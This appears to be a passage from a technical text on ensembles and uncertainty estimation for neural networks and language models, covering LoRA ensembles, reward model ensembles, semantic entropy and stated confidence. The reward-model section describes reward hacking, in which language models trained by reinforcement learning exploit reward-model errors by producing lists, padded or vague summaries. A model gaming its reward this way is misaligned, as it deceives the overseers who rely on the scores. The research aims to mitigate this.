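Giving ensemble members different designs makes them vary without pushing them away from the right answer. Kondratyuk and colleagues used an automated search to find sets of two or three networks that worked well together, varying their depth, width, layer type and image resolution. After full training, these mixed ensembles were no more accurate than single networks with the same delay on a phone, even assuming that the members ran in parallel. Copies of the best single network, trained from different seeds, gave the largest improvement. Kondratyuk and colleagues caution that they used one simple search method on one large image dataset, and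 that smaller or noisier data might give a different result.

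## Ensembles of pretrained and language models

The members of a deep ensemble differ because they are trained separately, and pretraining makes separate training very expensive. A company trains one large network on a broad collection of text or images, sometimes for hundreds of millions of dollars, and other developers fine-tune it for their own tasks. Few of those developers could pay for five pretraining runs, but most can afford to fine-tune the same pretrained model five times. Such an ensemble is cheap because its members differ only in a small trained part, but for the same reason they tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot correct.

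### What members lose by sharing their training

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much diversity an ensemble loses this way. They trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time, roughly one character. Partway through training they copied a model and continued each copy on the remaining text in a different order. Their measure of diversity was the amount by which the ensemble's loss is lower than its average member's, with the members combined by a normalised geometric mean. They compared the result with models that had trained separately from the start. If the members share a fraction s of the run, the fraction of diversity they lose is roughly

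0.857 × s^0.445

For an ensemble of five, this gives:

| Shared part of the run | Training, in full runs | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% |
| First 10% | 4.6 | 69% |
| First 50% | 3 | 37% |
| First 90% | 1.4 | 18% |

Sharing only the first tenth of training saves 8% of the computation and removes 31% of the diversity, so the earliest part of training matters most for diversity. This fits the idea that the loss has separate valleys and a network settles into one early. The last row is an extrapolation, because the longest shared stretch in the experiments was 62.5% of the run. It is also closest to common practice, since fine-tuning usually takes a small part of the total computation. However, the copies in the experiments continued training on the same kind of text, and fine-tuning on a new task may push members further apart.

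### Low-rank adapters

Storage is another obstacle. LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion weights, takes up 25 gigabytes, so five fine-tuned copies would take 125. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the copies. It keeps the pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction, called an adapter:

new weights = W + α · B · A

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is often 8, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers at rank 8, compared with 16.8 million in W. Only A starts with random values. B starts at zero, so every adapter initially leaves the pretrained model unchanged. LoRA adds a small change to the shared weights, whereas BatchEnsemble changes them by multiplication.

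Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five adapters on LLaMA-13b from different seeds. Each takes 30 megabytes and loads in 0.1 seconds, compared with six seconds for the full model, so the whole ensemble needs little more storage than one model. They fine-tuned it on six sets of multiple-choice questions, for 20 passes through the data. The ensembles' results got much worse as the training sets got smaller:

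| Questions | Training questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83 | 6 | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85 | 7 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86 | 9 | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69 | 19 | 1.46 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 60 | 28 | 2.72 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 411 | 41 | 40 | 4.04 |

Assigning 25% probability to each of four options gives an NLL of 1.39. Three of the ensembles had a worse NLL than this, although they chose the right answer more often than chance. Ensembling usually improved both accuracy and calibration over a single adapter, but it could not undo this much overfitting. Very strong weight decay on B, at least 10,000 times the usual setting, kept the NLL from exploding but often reduced accuracy somewhat. Combining it with an ensemble gave the best NLL.

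Monte Carlo dropout, with five passes through one adapter, improved only slightly on a single adapter. Wang and colleagues also found that the order of the training examples contributed more to the ensemble's gain than the random initial weights did. Fort and colleagues had found the opposite for networks trained from scratch, where the random seed sets every initial weight. Strong early stopping, or a penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions, could eliminate the gain from ensembling because it kept the members too close to their shared starting point.

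Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, trained five adapters on Mistral-7b, each with 3.4 million weights, about 0.05% of the model's total. Averaging their predictions greatly reduced the effect of overfitting on CommonsenseQA but made no significant difference on the two MMLU sets. After fine-tuning on the MMLU science and mathematics questions, the members disagreed more on new questions of that kind than on questions from the other two datasets, so disagreement was not a reliable sign of unfamiliar data in this experiment.

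Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared adapters with full retraining, branching from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through the run. Their formula predicts that fully retrained copies branched at that point keep about 30% of the diversity. Pairs of adapters had a quarter to half as much diversity as those copies, which leaves perhaps 8% to 15%. Raising the adapters' rank to half the layer's width still gave less than half the diversity of the fully retrained copies.

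Some researchers try to recover diversity by varying how they configure and train each ensemble member. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes five adapters on one frozen base that differ in rank, the layers they change, learning rate and the resampled data they train on. Their disagreement shows how much the answer depends on choices the data do not settle, but it cannot reveal an error in the frozen base.

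A single adapter may be enough for good calibration. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that one network with one adapter was better calibrated in most experiments than an ensemble of 16 conventionally fine-tuned networks. The paper suggests this is because so few weights can change, and calibration did worsen when the adapter's rank was too high. The result is consistent with the good calibration of fine-tuned image models under dataset shift.

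*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, found a similar result for language models. It tested ensembles of ten adapters, dropout, temperature scaling and several methods that estimate a distribution over the adapter's weights. On OpenBookQA, one adapter with a fitted temperature was competitive with two leading Bayesian methods at every model size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. This is partly because fine-tuning adds little on such tests. It raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the comparison mostly measured how well each method recalibrated an already accurate model. When Samplawski and colleagues enlarged the training set on another task, the results of all the methods converged.

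They also added noise to medical images and asked a fine-tuned model questions about them. A single adapter stayed confident in its wrong answers, while the Bayesian methods and the adapter with a fitted temperature became less certain. Sampling had a clearer advantage when they used uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, starting from only ten labeled examples. Ensembles did well there, but the better Bayesian methods often outperformed them with less training.

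Training an adapter took only 5 to 20 minutes, and running the ten one after another needed no more memory than running one. Adapters avoid most of the training computation and storage that an ensemble normally needs. But each of the ten needs its own pass through the whole model, so each answer takes much longer and much more computation than with a single adapter.

### Separately pretrained models

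For anyone who can afford to pretrain several models separately, ensembling them may become more worthwhile as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied families of public language models that come in several sizes, some with several random seeds per size. Larger models disagree less, but the error that averaging cannot remove falls faster than their disagreement. In one family, a model ten times as large had about 31% less disagreement and about 42% less of this remaining error. Averaging therefore removes a growing share of the error that better modelling could remove.

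If these trends hold, an ensemble will eventually beat one larger model with the same total number of weights. This prediction conflicts with Abe and colleagues' view that a larger network can replace the ensemble. In most of the tests the larger model had the lower loss, though its lead generally shrank as the models grew. In some model families, ensembles had the lower loss on specialised material, including music notation, chess games and mathematical proofs, where the members disagreed several times as much as elsewhere. The exact share of error that averaging removes is uncertain because nobody knows how well even a perfect model could predict text.

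### Reward models and the answers that exploit them

Shared errors do the most damage when a training process looks for them, as happens with reward models. To make a language model more helpful, developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. They then train a reward model, usually a pretrained language model with a single number as its output, to predict these choices:

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

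Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. A simpler method, best-of-n, samples n answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score.

Optimising answers against a reward model favours those that the model overrates. Past a certain point, scores keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. The search also produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. This is a form of dataset shift, so an ensemble is a natural remedy.

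Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the members' scores. Suppose five members all give a good answer 1.5, while a bad answer gets 5 from one member and 1 from the other four. The rules treat the bad answer as follows:

| Rule | Score of the bad answer | Chosen over the good one? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.8 | Yes |
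| Lowest score (worst case) | 1.0 | No |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.52 | No |

The mean can still reward an answer that one member badly overrates. The other two rules are conservative and need only one member, or a minority, to disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three are cases of one formula:

score = −β log(average of exp(−r / β))

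Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A very large β gives the mean, and a very small one gives the lowest score. The first two terms of an expansion of the formula give the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, the full formula gives the bad answer 1.22, but the two-term version gives it 0.52, which is below every member's score. The variance rule can thus give a lower score than the full formula when one member is far from the rest.

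Coste and colleagues used a large reward model with seven billion weights in place of human judges to label the training pairs for much smaller reward models. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They built each ensemble from five copies of one pretrained model, each with a new random output layer and a new data order. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles raised the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. The two conservative rules never overoptimised in these tests, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

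Overoptimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a divergence penalty with a small weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which limited the language model's improvement. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

### Errors that every reward model shares

The copies in that study shared their pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out examples like the training data. But two models with different pretraining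 seeds scored different answers highest, out of 16, more than half the time.

The researchers compared ensembles of five that differed in their pretraining seeds with ensembles of five that shared one pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
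|---|---|
| One model | 85.3 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0 |

Different pretraining seeds gave more than twice the gain and led to the least reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model acting as judge did indeed find more hacking. The advantage of different pretraining seeds fits the branching experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, and it may explain why Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported in 2022 that ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from one base were of little use.

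Even separately pretrained members shared faults. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Training for summary quality produced summaries that were twice as long and copied more of the original text. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be false. All the members gave these changes high scores, so no way of combining the scores would have caught them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members had learned similar rules from the same preferences and extended them in the same direction, far beyond the data.

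*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the language model trained on it approaches the one that the members' average preferences would produce, with any bias in that average. For example, if each member's score is the true quality plus a shared error of 1 and an independent error with variance 1, the mean squared error of the averaged score is 2 with one member and 1.2 with five, and it never falls below 1.

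Using models from different developers does not reliably remove the errors they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average judgment of four models from four families. One of the four was the model in training, which could have made the judges easier to exploit. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising.

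If fine-tuned copies of one base model differ little, developers may lose little by using a method that needs less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three separate output layers did about as well as three full models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four designs that need less compute than full ensembles: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. None was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more. Designs that keep the starting model frozen did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference-ranked pairs of answers than when it was a general language model. The study measured the accuracy and calibration of the scores but did not run reinforcement learning, so it does not show which design would best resist exploitation.

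### From token probabilities to answer probabilities

Most users of language models have only one model, and the simplest way to get its confidence is from its output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, one can keep only the probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to sum to one. The model is then an ordinary classifier, and temperature scaling works as it does for image classifiers.

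Pretrained language models often need little recalibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public models and reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make the same models badly overconfident, as the multiple-choice results show. Training on human preferences also distorts their probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work in which the confidence that preference-trained models stated in words was more reliable than their output probabilities.

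Free text raises a different problem because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital is Paris" 25%. No single wording has a probability above 50%, but the model gives the same answer 95% of the time. Changing the temperature cannot combine the probabilities of the three wordings.

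### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023. As *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) summarises it, the method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other.

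Suppose four of five sampled answers name Paris in different words and one names Lyon. The groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 2.32 bits, the maximum for five samples, and the model would look completely uncertain. With five samples, semantic entropy can take only seven values, so the measure is coarse. It is also not a probability, and a developer needs labelled examples to find out how often answers at each value are right.

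The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with models offered only as a service, as *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But sampling five answers takes five times the computation of one, the same as a five-member ensemble, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 20 further checks.

Unlike the votes of an ensemble, the sampled answers all come from the same weights. More samples give a better estimate of that model's distribution over answers but no information about what a different model would have answered. Suppose one model answers Lyon 95% of the time and another, trained from a different seed, answers Paris 95% of the time. Five samples from the first model will all be Lyon 77% of the time, giving a semantic entropy of zero, although comparing the two models would reveal the uncertainty.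 *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that semantic entropy misses errors a model makes consistently, and suggests that the token probabilities might still be low in such cases.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures variation within one model separately from variation between models. For the first, it takes five random samples from a single model. For the second, it takes the answer each of five adapters gives under greedy decoding and computes the semantic entropy of those five answers. Because the adapters share a base model, the second measure will miss most of the disagreement that separately pretrained models would show.

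### Stated confidence

One can also ask a model how sure it is, which needs only one answer and no access to probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and evaluated it with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than calibrated random guessing.

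In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A single correction for all questions, like a single temperature, would therefore improve calibration on the hard questions and hurt it on the easy ones. Models that reason at length before answering gave more finely graded confidence.
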